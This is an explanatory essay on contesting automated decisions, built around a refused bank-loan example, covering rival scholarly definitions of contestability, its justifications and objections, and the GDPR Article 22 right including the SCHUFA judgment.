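# Contestability of AI decisions: theoretical frameworks and their practical application

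## What it means to contest an automated decision

Contestability is the ability of people affected by an automated decision to challenge it and have it reconsidered, changed or withdrawn. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or largely. Such decisions now help determine who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Courts and public offices have long heard appeals against human decisions, and lawmakers and international bodies have extended the idea to software. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants a right to contest certain automated decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, recommends that those who run AI systems "enable those adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its outcome". In 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight ethical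 principles for AI.

People who agree that automated decisions should be contestable disagree about what that means. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 public submissions on the Australian proposal that touched on contesting, appeal or redress. The companies, universities, public bodies and individuals who wrote them saw contestability as a protection for individuals and expected it to need the same processes as a challenge to a human decision, but they did not agree on what it is. Scholars disagree too, so a bank that wants to make its lending contestable will build quite different things depending on whose definition it adopts.

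### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank uses a machine-learning model, a program that finds statistical patterns in the records of past borrowers. From her features, which are measured properties such as her income, her debts and the length of her credit history, the model estimates the probability that she will repay at 0.73. The bank lends only above 0.80, so it rejects her application and explains in a letter that her credit history is too short and her debts are too high for her income. She believes she would repay.

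The applicant is the decision subject, the person about whom the bank decides. The bank is the decision maker, the organisation that uses the system and answers for its decisions, even if it bought the model from someone else. If the applicant can challenge the refusal, a reviewer with the authority to change it has to look at it again. Third parties may also be involved, such as a debt adviser who helps her, a consumer association that acts for many applicants, or a regulator. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), Lyons and colleagues want organisations to settle in advance what people may contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what type of review applies. None of this is obvious even for a single loan, since the applicant might dispute the figure for her debts, the score, the threshold of 0.80, or the bank's use of a model at all.

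It also matters how much of the decision the software makes. If the letter goes out before anyone at the bank has looked at the case, the decision is fully automated. In decision support, the model supplies a score and a loan officer decides. The line between the two is not always clear. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect made an automated decision. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the score.

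Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, explains why a conscientious loan officer might do the same. If a system usually outperforms people, an officer who overrules it has to explain to the employer why it failed this time, so Sarra expects the officer to confirm its output. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, therefore recommends in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* looking beyond a person's presence to their authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

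An applicant can find it harder to contest a decision when an officer makes it with the help of a score. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that she would have to find out how the officer used the score, because people can misuse a sound prediction or compensate for a poor one. They set this case aside and assume full automation, but grant that the assumption is unrealistic in the many fields where rules require a human in the loop.

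### Rival definitions

Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017), in *Designing Contestability*, write about humans challenging machine predictions. Their case was software that evaluated how psychotherapists delivered therapy. The therapists were both expert users of the system and the people it assessed. Hirsch's group wanted them to be able to correct errors and record disagreement, so that nobody would use the output "as a blunt assessment tool". Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, also develop the concept for professionals who rely on expert decision-support systems. In a bank, that professional is the loan officer. The applicant does not use the system, so a definition built around its users can exclude her unless the bank gives her a way to challenge the decision.

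Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, starts instead from the decision subject's legal right to human intervention. At a minimum, users and third parties should be able to "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision" (quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, 2021). Almada also wants people to be able to dispute the hypotheses and design choices behind a system at each stage of its development. A year before the applicant seeks a loan, for example, a panel of borrowers might object to the bank's plan to use postcodes as a feature. Almada expects that involving a representative sample of stakeholders will expose risks and leave fewer decisions to contest afterwards.

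For Sarra, to contest a decision is to perform "an articulate act of defense", which calls for an exchange of arguments that ends in a judgment. Sarra takes this idea from the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the step at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of the dispute for the judge. Contesting therefore requires the right to be heard, the right to bring evidence, and a decision by someone equally distant from both sides. Human intervention alone is not enough. If a bank employee reruns an application, sees 0.73 again and confirms the refusal, the applicant has not contested it in Sarra's sense, because she gave no reasons and nobody answered any.

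Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, treat contestability as a quality of systems, which should be "open and responsive to disputes throughout their life cycle". An earlier definition by Alfrink's group, which Huang and Grote quote, ties this openness to "a procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers", so it covers both Almada's early stages and some of Sarra's exchange. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability more broadly, as any ability of affected people to challenge, scrutinise and influence either a system's immediate outcomes or its future decision-making. In their mathematical version, a contestation succeeds if it corrects the decision or leads to some change in the system, such as a model update or an audit, so the applicant could succeed without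 getting the loan.

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a decision subject can use to demand that the decision maker revoke a decision. They use "revoke" to cover several remedies, including review, correction and rerunning the procedure. The information need not explain anything. For example, the fact that the model was unusually uncertain about an applicant could alone help her. But the information must be compelling, and they distinguish a triggering standard, under which it is enough to start a review, from an overturn standard, under which it is enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, so the applicant needs to show only a serious possibility of error.

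They choose this narrow scope because the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be very different from what one refused applicant can use, and separate concepts help designers see which they are supplying. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, also consider only the reversal of individual decisions, and ask what evidence should lead a decision maker to reverse one.

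Some of this disagreement arises because the definitions describe different kinds of thing. Alfrink and colleagues describe a property of a system, Sarra describes a right with a procedure attached, and Huang and Grote describe a supply of information. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* adds the social activity of challenging a system, which includes whistleblowing by employees. A bank can have one of these without the others. It might provide plenty of information but have no procedure for receiving a challenge, or run a careful procedure that no applicant ever uses.

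### Explanation, justification and recourse

The letter the applicant received is an explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) opens with nearly the same case, in which a lender refuses a woman because of her insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio. She understands the decision, but she cannot verify that the lender read her data correctly, test whether a change would alter the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. An explanation gives her the reasons for the refusal, and the lender chooses what to include. To contest the refusal, she must be able to question whether it was right and direct the inquiry herself.

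Moreira and colleagues hold that contestation without explanation is arbitrary. That seems too strong for simple errors. If the bank shows the applicant her file and she finds that it still lists a debt she paid off last year, she can contest the refusal without any explanation of the model. Other disputes need more than an explanation of the model. Sarra distinguishes how a system reached its result from why anyone should accept it. With a full description of how the model calculated her score of 0.73, the applicant may still want to know why the bank thinks it fair to refuse people at that score.

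The bank might reply by citing the model's record. Huang and Grote call this justification, the defence of a system as a whole for everyone it will assess. Experts provide it through validation, audits and monitoring, and the organisation carries the burden of proof. If the model is right about 95 per cent of applicants, the bank has a good reason to use it, but the applicant needs a reason to think she is among the other 5 per cent. Even a model that performs equally well across demographic groups may have treated her wrongly.

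According to Huang and Grote, contestation requires the decision subject to detect the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes an opposing view from human-rights scholarship, that the organisation must demonstrate that its decision was fair once someone contests it. The difference matters a good deal to an applicant who has little information beyond the decision letter.

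Recourse is advice on what a person can change about themselves to get a better decision next time. It usually comes as a counterfactual explanation, which states a small change in the person's data that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the bank was right and that she would have defaulted. By following the advice, she changes both the bank's decision and whether she would repay. An applicant who contests the decision argues that she would have repaid all along, so only the decision has to change.

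Huang and Grote add that recourse aims at a future decision and contestation at a past one. Recourse presumes cooperation, whereas contestation is adversarial, because the bank may prefer that its errors stay hidden. The two also require different information. For recourse, the applicant needs to know about features she can change, such as her savings. To show discrimination, she needs to know what would have happened had her race or age been different, even though she cannot change either.

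The term "recourse" is used inconsistently, which causes confusion. The Australian discussion paper used "recourse mechanisms" for avenues of appeal. Moreira and colleagues list "enabling recourse" among the purposes of contestability, by which they mean disputing an outcome, but elsewhere they describe recourse as a subset of contestability. The loan example suggests that recourse in the sense of advice is not a subset, because an applicant who takes a second job to raise her income has not challenged the decision.

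### Oversight, complaint and resistance

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It concentrates on oversight in real time, before an output takes effect. At the bank, this might be an employee who checks a sample of refusals each morning. The employee may catch the error in the applicant's case, but the bank decides whether to look, without involving the applicant. Human review within a contestation begins when the applicant challenges the decision.

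Contesting an automated decision is meaningless if the people involved cannot change anything. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

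Sarra also distinguishes contesting from several similar acts. If the applicant writes to say that the refusal upset her, she has complained, and the bank can file the letter without answering it. If she says the model is crude, she has expressed an opinion. If she demands that the bank stop processing her data, she is challenging the processing rather than the decision, and the GDPR has a separate right to object for certain cases of that kind. She contests the refusal when she gives reasons why it is wrong and demands that the bank answer them and decide again. Ordinary complaints desks sometimes change decisions too, so in practice the distinction depends on whether the bank has to respond to the substance of what she says.

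She could also quietly work around the system. If she learns how the model weighs debts, she might move one into a relative's name for a month and apply again. Huang and Grote worry about such manipulation because privileged people can do it more easily, which may deepen existing inequalities. It is covert resistance rather than contestation, because the bank receives no demand, nobody reconsiders the first refusal, and the next applicant faces the same model. An employee who reports the model's faults outside official channels does make a demand, even if the bank punishes them for it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* observes that societies encourage some forms of contestation, such as demonstrations, and penalise others, such as vandalism during them. Whether an act is legitimate is therefore a separate question from whether it is contestation.

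### Three hard cases

A decision can be correct under an unjust rule. Freiesleben and colleagues judge correctness by the decision maker's own standard. They call a refusal normatively correct if the applicant would have defaulted, and epistemically correct if the true probability of repayment, for someone with her features, does not exceed the bank's threshold. Suppose the bank's data are accurate and the true probability is 0.73, which falls short of the 0.80 threshold only because the bank counts the default rate in her neighbourhood. The refusal is epistemically correct, but she objects that the bank should not judge her by her neighbours.

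Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can challenge a decision maker's principles or its tolerance for risk, but they consider only challenges to the beliefs on which it acted. This narrower scope has a practical advantage, because most disputes are negotiated and never reach a court, and a bank committed to its own principles has to yield to good evidence that it has misapplied them. Huang and Grote's account is somewhat broader. An applicant could show that changing one inadmissible feature would have reversed the decision, but some normative, institutional or legal framework has to rule that feature out. If none does, she needs a wider conception of contestability. Sarra allows a demand for reasons to extend to the premises on which an organisation chose to automate. Almada would open the choice of features to dispute while the bank is still making it.

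In a second version of the story, the woman does not apply for a loan. The bank's software scans the files of existing customers and offers a loan to those who score above 0.80. She scores 0.73 and hears nothing. The EDPS warns that people may not know that they are subject to automated decisions. This problem also occurs outside marketing. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that American states using algorithms had failed to tell people of decisions about them.

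Huang and Grote's definition starts from a person who receives an unfavourable decision. It correctly implies that the decision here is not contestable, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for informing her. Sarra's exchange cannot start without her either. However, Sarra argues that Article 22 should be read as a prohibition on organisations, and not only as a right for individuals to invoke, so that no organisation can profit from a person's inaction. Almada's mention of third parties is useful for the same reason, since a regulator or a consumer association could contest the screening on behalf of people who don't know about it.

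The third case is a harm that can be seen only across a group. Stewart cites a $365,000 settlement that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reached in 2023 with iTutorGroup, whose hiring algorithm filtered out applicants over 55. The commission could show this because it could examine many applicants' results together. Someone who knew only of their own rejection could not have seen the pattern. Our loan applicant's letter would read the same whether or not the bank refused people from her district twice as often as others.

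Huang and Grote note that a telling counterfactual about one person does not establish discrimination against that person's group, and that a model may harm a group without harming every member of it. Similarly, Moreira and colleagues point out that remedying individual grievances may leave a systemic harm in place unless someone collects the grievances and looks for patterns.

### What the narrow and broad definitions miss

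All three cases fit poorly with the narrow definitions, which presuppose an individual who knows of the decision and disputes it by standards already in force. These definitions also leave the institution's role largely unspecified. Stewart lists five ways in which contestation fails, and better information for the applicant would fix only two of them: she may not know why the bank refused her, or she may know the reason but be unable to verify it. In the other three, she has good evidence but nowhere to send it, the appeals desk follows no published criteria, or the bank admits the error but does not correct its record. Huang and Grote recognise that contestation depends on such background conditions, which is why they speak of information only "as a basis" for a demand. Even so, a designer could meet their definition without anyone at the bank being obliged to read the applicant's challenge.

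The broad definitions cover the panel of borrowers, the regulator and the pattern across a district, but they lose the applicant's claim to an answer. A bank could consult borrowers, monitor its model and revise it every quarter in response to criticism, and call this openness to dispute without ever reading her letter. Huang and Grote object that Alfrink's definition absorbs much of what they call justification. The loan example partly supports them, since most of those activities would help to show that the bank is justified in using the model, and few would help her to show that it was wrong about her. It is also hard to say when a bank has been responsive enough over a system's whole life, whereas she, the bank and a regulator can all check whether her evidence led to a review.

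## Why decisions should be open to challenge, and the objections

People who define contestability differently often want it for different reasons. Some want a rejected loan applicant to be able to correct a mistake. Others think the bank owes her an answer even if it made no mistake. Some expect people to accept decisions more readily if they can question them, and others want the public to have a say in the values a system applies. Each reason supports a separate argument for contestability and faces its own objection.

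### Correcting errors

Every model is wrong about some people, however well it performs on average, and those people often know facts missing from the model's data. If they can bring these facts to a reviewer, the reviewer can correct errors that testing would have missed. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern does not hold for him.

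Australia's Robodebt scheme made errors of a similar kind on a large scale. The software compared welfare payments with tax records and sent debt notices to people who seemed to have received too much. The government removed human oversight in 2016 (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024, *The Right to Contestation*). In many cases the software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits only in the other six, when she earned nothing. The software would assume she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and bill her for benefits she was entitled to. She knew when she had worked, which the tax record didn't show because it gave only the total. According to *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022), once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own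 case.

One objection is that appeals may help persistent people more than wronged ones. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants would have filed a complaint if their father were not a lawyer. Huang and Grote add that Behm may not have realised that his disorder was relevant, much as a patient with a headache may not know which of her habits to mention to the doctor.

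Legal cases show a similar imbalance. In Stewart's collection of 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions, government agencies and well-resourced public interest organisations obtained evidence about the system in all 85 of their resolved cases. Claimants with such evidence succeeded in 93 per cent of resolved cases, while those without it succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that this difference in success rates almost certainly reflects selection, since strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win.

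Reviewers can also add errors. Suppose 200 refused applicants appeal, the bank was wrong about 5 per cent of them, and reviewers judge 90 per cent of cases correctly. The reviewers will reverse 9 of the 10 wrong refusals, but also 19 of the 190 correct ones, so the bank ends up with 20 errors instead of 10. If the bank had been wrong about 30 per cent of those who appealed, the reviewers would have corrected 54 errors and added 14. In general, if reviewers are equally accurate on right and wrong decisions, review reduces errors only when the share of wrong decisions among those challenged exceeds the reviewers' error rate. The bank can raise that share by asking for some evidence of error before it opens a review, but this again favours people who can get help. Applicants whom the bank wrongly approved never appeal, so appeals correct only wrong refusals.

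One partial reply, for errors in the data, is Huang and Grote's suggestion that the bank show each applicant their record and ask whether it is correct. This helps timid applicants as much as persistent ones. Persistent applicants may also help the others, because individual challenges can reveal systemic errors, as Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out in recommendations on government use of automated systems. If one fruit picker shows that averaging produced a false debt, the agency can recalculate everyone's debts. But when an error affects only one person, its correction still depends on whether that person appeals.

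### Answering a judgment about oneself

The argument from autonomy and dignity does not depend on how many errors appeals correct. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), by Alfrink's group, presents contestability as a way to ensure that local governments' AI systems respect human rights to autonomy and dignity. Vredenburgh develops the autonomy argument in the most detail, as part of a defence of a right to explanation.

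Some institutions are ones people cannot reasonably avoid, because the institutions exercise coercive power or distribute goods that people need for a fair chance in life. People subject to them have a strong interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put their interests and values to decision makers, plan their conduct by the institution's rules, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes. Without this ability, the institution's power over them is neither fair nor legitimate. Opaque rules take it away. In Kafka's *The Trial*, for example, the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Explanations are necessary to restore the ability, and Vredenburgh argues that the burden of providing them is tolerable. But someone refused benefits also needs an appeals process to have any chance of overturning the refusal, and needs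 the explanation to judge whether to appeal.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue instead that decision makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge. These duties concern both what decision makers believe about a person and how they act on those beliefs. Using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. On either account, the loan applicant may have a claim against the bank even if she would have defaulted.

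Critics reply that human institutions often give people no such chance, so demanding it of software is a double standard. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that a loan officer may be swayed within seconds by an applicant's clothes and later invent a respectable reason, often without noticing. However, they are objecting to the demand to inspect a model's inner workings. They regard the possibility of review as part of the rule of law, and they support some right to explanation, as long as the explanations resemble the reasons people ordinarily give for their actions.

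Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases no right to an explanation exists, and that its defenders have no good grounds for demanding more justification for automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of science policy. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that biased algorithms are much easier to fix than biased judges, whose rulings appeal courts typically review with deference.

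Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the objection as two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the second premise, arguing that human opacity is fairly stable and uniform, whereas AI systems differ widely and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. This argument is persuasive for a complex model trained on unusual data, but less so for a simple scorecard that a bank has used for twenty years. Stewart adds that software should be treated differently because lawyers can cross-examine a loan officer but not a model, and because a model repeats the same decision across thousands of cases.

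Vredenburgh's simpler reply is to accept that the same standard applies to everyone. The argument covers any institution that people cannot avoid, and Kafka was writing about a human bureaucracy. If the bank's loan officers also refuse people without giving reasons, the bank has wronged those people too. This seems the better reply, since it does not depend on how AI differs from people. It does increase the burden, because the standard then applies to every opaque office as well as every opaque model. Vredenburgh answers that the law already imposes such burdens in many areas. For example, under British guidance on workplace discipline, employers should have clear rules and keep records of their reasons.

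### Accepting an unwelcome decision

The argument from procedural justice is that people cooperate more readily with an authority if they believe it exercises its power rightfully. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that this belief is widespread among the people subject to that power. According to the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose work Abiri draws on, the belief depends on more than whether people get the outcome they want. They also care whether they could state their case (voice), whether the decision maker was impartial (neutrality) and treated them with respect, and whether they could understand its explanation. A good appeal can provide all of these, so an organisation that wants people to accept its decisions has a reason to offer one, even if its model is very accurate. Abiri gives the example of social media companies,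 which greatly expanded people's ability to publish but still faced a crisis of trust because the public questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules.

But if acceptance is the aim, the appearance of an appeal may be enough. A bank could have a courteous employee listen to each refused applicant, send a sympathetic letter, and never reverse a decision. Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even the censorship of online speech seem more legitimate to respondents in China. Voice, neutrality and respect had a larger effect, but the bank's employee could provide at least the appearance of those too. Abiri also draws on Lauren Edelman's account of how organisations win deference by displaying policies and review boards that change little in practice.

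Abiri answers that "theatrical" appeals backfire because they teach people that the process is a performance. To prevent this, Abiri would not let the company choose which cases reviewers may hear, would guarantee reviewers access to the record, and would keep a public register of appeals, outcomes and the rule changes that followed. Experiments on perceived fairness can test whether people recognise an empty appeal, and the Chinese result suggests that they may not. If they do not, Tyler's findings give the bank no reason to prefer a real appeal to a convincing imitation. The reasons to prefer a real one are then that an imitation corrects no errors and leaves the applicant without a genuine answer.

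### A forum for lasting disagreement

Even if the bank's data are correct and its reviewer has heard the applicant fairly, the applicant's debt adviser may think a threshold of 0.80 is too strict. The adviser and the bank can agree on all the facts but disagree about how many reliable borrowers it is acceptable to refuse to avoid one default.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that irreconcilable conflict is always possible in politics. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) summarises Mouffe's distinction between antagonism, in which opponents treat each other as enemies and deny each other's legitimacy, and agonism, in which they contest each other's positions as adversaries under shared democratic rules. Agonism can be angry as long as each side accepts the other's right to take part, so a forum for it should not exclude people for raising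 their voices.

Automated decisions should be open to challenge if the systems that make them build in one answer to a question on which people will go on disagreeing. These systems often do, and adding variety to their outputs may not help. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers planning questions from several perspectives but always assumes that accessibility is a stable visual property. People who dispute such an assumption need somewhere to challenge it, or their opponents can go on ignoring them. Kate Crawford proposed agonism in 2016 as an ideal for the engineers of algorithms, and Alfrink has since applied it to public services. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) want citizens to be able to shape the processes behind decisions as well as understand the decisions made about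 them.

One difficulty is that disputes have to end, since the bank needs a threshold when it opens on Monday. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* recommends "provisional consensus", which deals with this well enough. Under it, a decision stands for now, with public reasons, a record of dissent and a route to revision. The bank might fix the threshold at 0.80 for a year, publish the objections of a borrowers' association, and reopen the question when it has new figures on defaults.

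Inequality inside the forum is harder to deal with. Mouffe's condition that adversaries recognise each other's right to take part does not make them equally powerful, and the bank holds the data, employs the experts and probably sets the agenda. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithmic system that used a second nationality as one indicator of fraud led to false accusations against as many as 26,000 people between 2013 and 2019. Collins and colleagues observe that people with low incomes and insecure citizenship are less likely to challenge a government, and may lack the money to see a challenge through. A forum alone would not have changed this. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* proposes that public bodies buy such systems only with evidence that the affected communities helped to frame the problem. That would involve people earlier, but they could still be outnumbered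 and outspent.

### The burden on individuals

All four arguments depend on someone taking the trouble to challenge a decision. Collins and colleagues complain that explainable AI and GDPR notices still leave users to work out what their actions will lead to in complex systems. A person who deals with automated decisions from a lender, a landlord, an employer and a benefits office could spend a good part of her life disputing them. Vredenburgh recognises that this would undermine the autonomy that the right to challenge was meant to protect, since people also have an interest in pursuing other plans.

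The burden is hard to reduce with better explanations alone. A brief explanation may be too vague to use, a detailed one may be useless without an expert, and tailoring explanations to each person would cost the decision maker too much. Vredenburgh therefore proposes explanations that state the general rules, together with free help from experts and advocates, whose role is modelled on that of the welfare caseworker. When the US state of Indiana tried automating welfare eligibility decisions, people received denial notices for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many cases can also spot patterns across them.

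Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Contestability on the Margins*, would shift some of the work to the system. It could request more information when a case falls close to the threshold, and offer to connect applicants with someone who can help instead of printing a telephone number. Our applicant, who scored 0.73, might then have been able to explain her debts before the bank refused her. Karusala and colleagues still consider human intermediaries essential for the most vulnerable applicants, and these intermediaries have to be paid. Vredenburgh would base the spending on the stakes. The case for free human experts is strongest where decisions impose harms or withhold entitlements, while AI advisers might be enough for some decisions that distribute benefits.

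### Gaming

Anyone who learns the rules of a system can exploit them. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists "gaming the system" as an objection to full transparency, along with the loss of privacy and of companies' competitive edge. For example, a loan applicant who hides a debt in a relative's name may look less risky without being any more likely to repay.

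The objection is weaker against contestation than against recourse, because an applicant who appeals cannot change the facts behind a past decision. The next applicant, however, may learn from her case which facts to change. Vredenburgh suggests telling people what causes good outcomes, such as repayment, rather than which proxies the decision maker measures. A university that knows a ranking counts recreational facilities may build some without making its students better off. If it knows what improves student welfare, it has a reason to provide that instead. This works only to the extent that the ranking, or the bank's model, rewards those causes, because people who discover a rewarded proxy will still gain from it.

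Stewart would allow people to test a system with altered versions of their own data, but only after an adverse decision and with a limit of 50 queries. For fraud detection and national security, licensed representatives would do the testing. Organisations can also cheat by detecting test queries and answering them fairly while continuing to discriminate in live decisions, much as carmakers have cheated in emissions tests. Stewart's remedies include unannounced audits and penalties for treating test queries differently. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to limit who can learn what about a model, but a weak reason to refuse appeals.

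### What the bank would have to build

Suppose the bank can afford one reform. If the aim is to correct errors, it could show applicants their files, accept corrections and run the model again, without a hearing. It would judge the reform by comparing error rates, and it should stop using its reviewers if they were less accurate than the model. Under the argument from autonomy, the bank must also give the applicant reasons, help her understand them and respond to what she says, whatever the effect on the error rate.

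If the bank wants people to accept its refusals, it needs an impartial reviewer who listens, replies promptly and explains the result in plain language. This would not satisfy the debt adviser, because the reviewer can change individual loan decisions but not the threshold. To satisfy the adviser, the bank would need a body that includes borrowers and can change its lending rules, and a date for reopening each decision. These reforms can conflict. A quick automatic correction gives the applicant no hearing, and a confidential settlement may satisfy her but leave the public with nothing to debate.

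Lawmakers face a similar choice. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) distinguish four archetypes of contestation by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and whether it emphasises procedure or substantive rights. A law might, for instance, require the bank to answer every appeal within thirty days, or forbid it to refuse credit unreasonably. The bank could comply with the first law and still reject every appeal. If a framework recommends contestability without stating its purpose, the bank cannot use it to decide whether to hire reviewers, pay for advocates or give borrowers a vote on the threshold.

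## The legal right to contest a decision

The best-known legal right to contest an automated decision is in Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and says that an EU directive of 1995 turned this into a general right. Only a few words of Article 22 concern contesting a decision, so a bank that wants to comply must work out most of the details from court judgments and regulators' guidance.

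### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right applies if there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The refused loan applicant easily meets the last condition. A recital, a passage in the law's preamble that guides its interpretation, gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. The word "decision" is also broad, according to an opinion by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024). In a Dutch collective action against Uber, the foundation WIE International argues that the company makes such a decision whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses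 which driver to offer the ride to.

The word "solely" is harder to apply. Suppose a loan officer at the bank clicks "confirm" on 300 refusals every morning. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be meaningful rather than token, so these refusals would still fall under Article 22. If the officer spent ten minutes on each file and reversed one refusal in twenty, the bank could plausibly argue that a person had decided. If that argument succeeded, the applicant would lose the right to contest under Article 22, even though the officer's use of the score might make the decision harder to challenge. Article 22 sets no minimum for the time an officer must spend or the authority they must have.

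Not all lawyers share Sarra's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition rather than a right that a person has to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, stress that the choice between these readings has far-reaching consequences for both sides. If Article 22 is only a right, the bank may automate its refusals until somebody objects, whereas under a prohibition it needs a legal exception before it automates any. The authorities' guidelines treated it as a prohibition, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023.

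### Scores from another company

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the agency to disclose the data it held on them and erase entries they said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the lender chose whether to lend.

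The court rejected this argument in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law. The lender would have made the decision without knowing how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would know but would not owe the person an explanation, because it had not made the decision.

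Suppose our applicant's bank had bought her score of 0.73 from such an agency. Because the bank refuses everyone below 0.80, it draws strongly on the score, and she can challenge the agency. If the agency has overstated her debts, it can correct them and calculate a new score. But only the bank can lower the threshold or approve the loan. Neither Article 22 nor the judgment sets out how the two companies should divide responsibility for her challenge, or whether one must pass it to the other. There is also no test for whether a bank that weighs the score alongside other evidence draws on it "strongly".

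### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The rule is stricter if the decision is based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The decision maker then needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

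Our bank would probably rely on the contract exception, but it would have to show that automation was necessary, even though people can make lending decisions without it. Under the authorities' guidelines, the bank must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. A bank that receives 50,000 applications a month has a better argument than one that receives 50, but the GDPR sets no threshold. Relying on consent would also be difficult, because it must be freely given, and an applicant who has no other way to get a loan may have little choice.

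If the bank relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the applicant, at a minimum, obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must lay down suitable safeguards, but they need not be these three. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public summary, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, covers all three exceptions together and says that the safeguards "may include" human intervention. Our applicant could easily miss that she is entitled to human intervention under the contract exception.

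The right to contest presumably adds something to the other two rights, so it seems to require the bank to consider her objection and be willing to change its decision. But Article 22 does not define contesting, so the bank could choose anything from Sarra's full exchange of reasons to a brief review.

### Handling the applicant's challenge

Suppose the applicant writes to the bank that her debts are lower than its letter states and that she has never missed a payment. If the bank's figure for her debts is wrong, a separate article of the GDPR entitles her to have it corrected. Her second point is harder to address, because the model may already have counted her payment record in her favour. Article 22 does not list acceptable grounds for contesting a decision, so the bank has to decide whether to consider only errors in the data or also objections to the model and the threshold. It must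 also decide how much proof to demand, although some scholars argue that the GDPR already entitles people to certain evidence.

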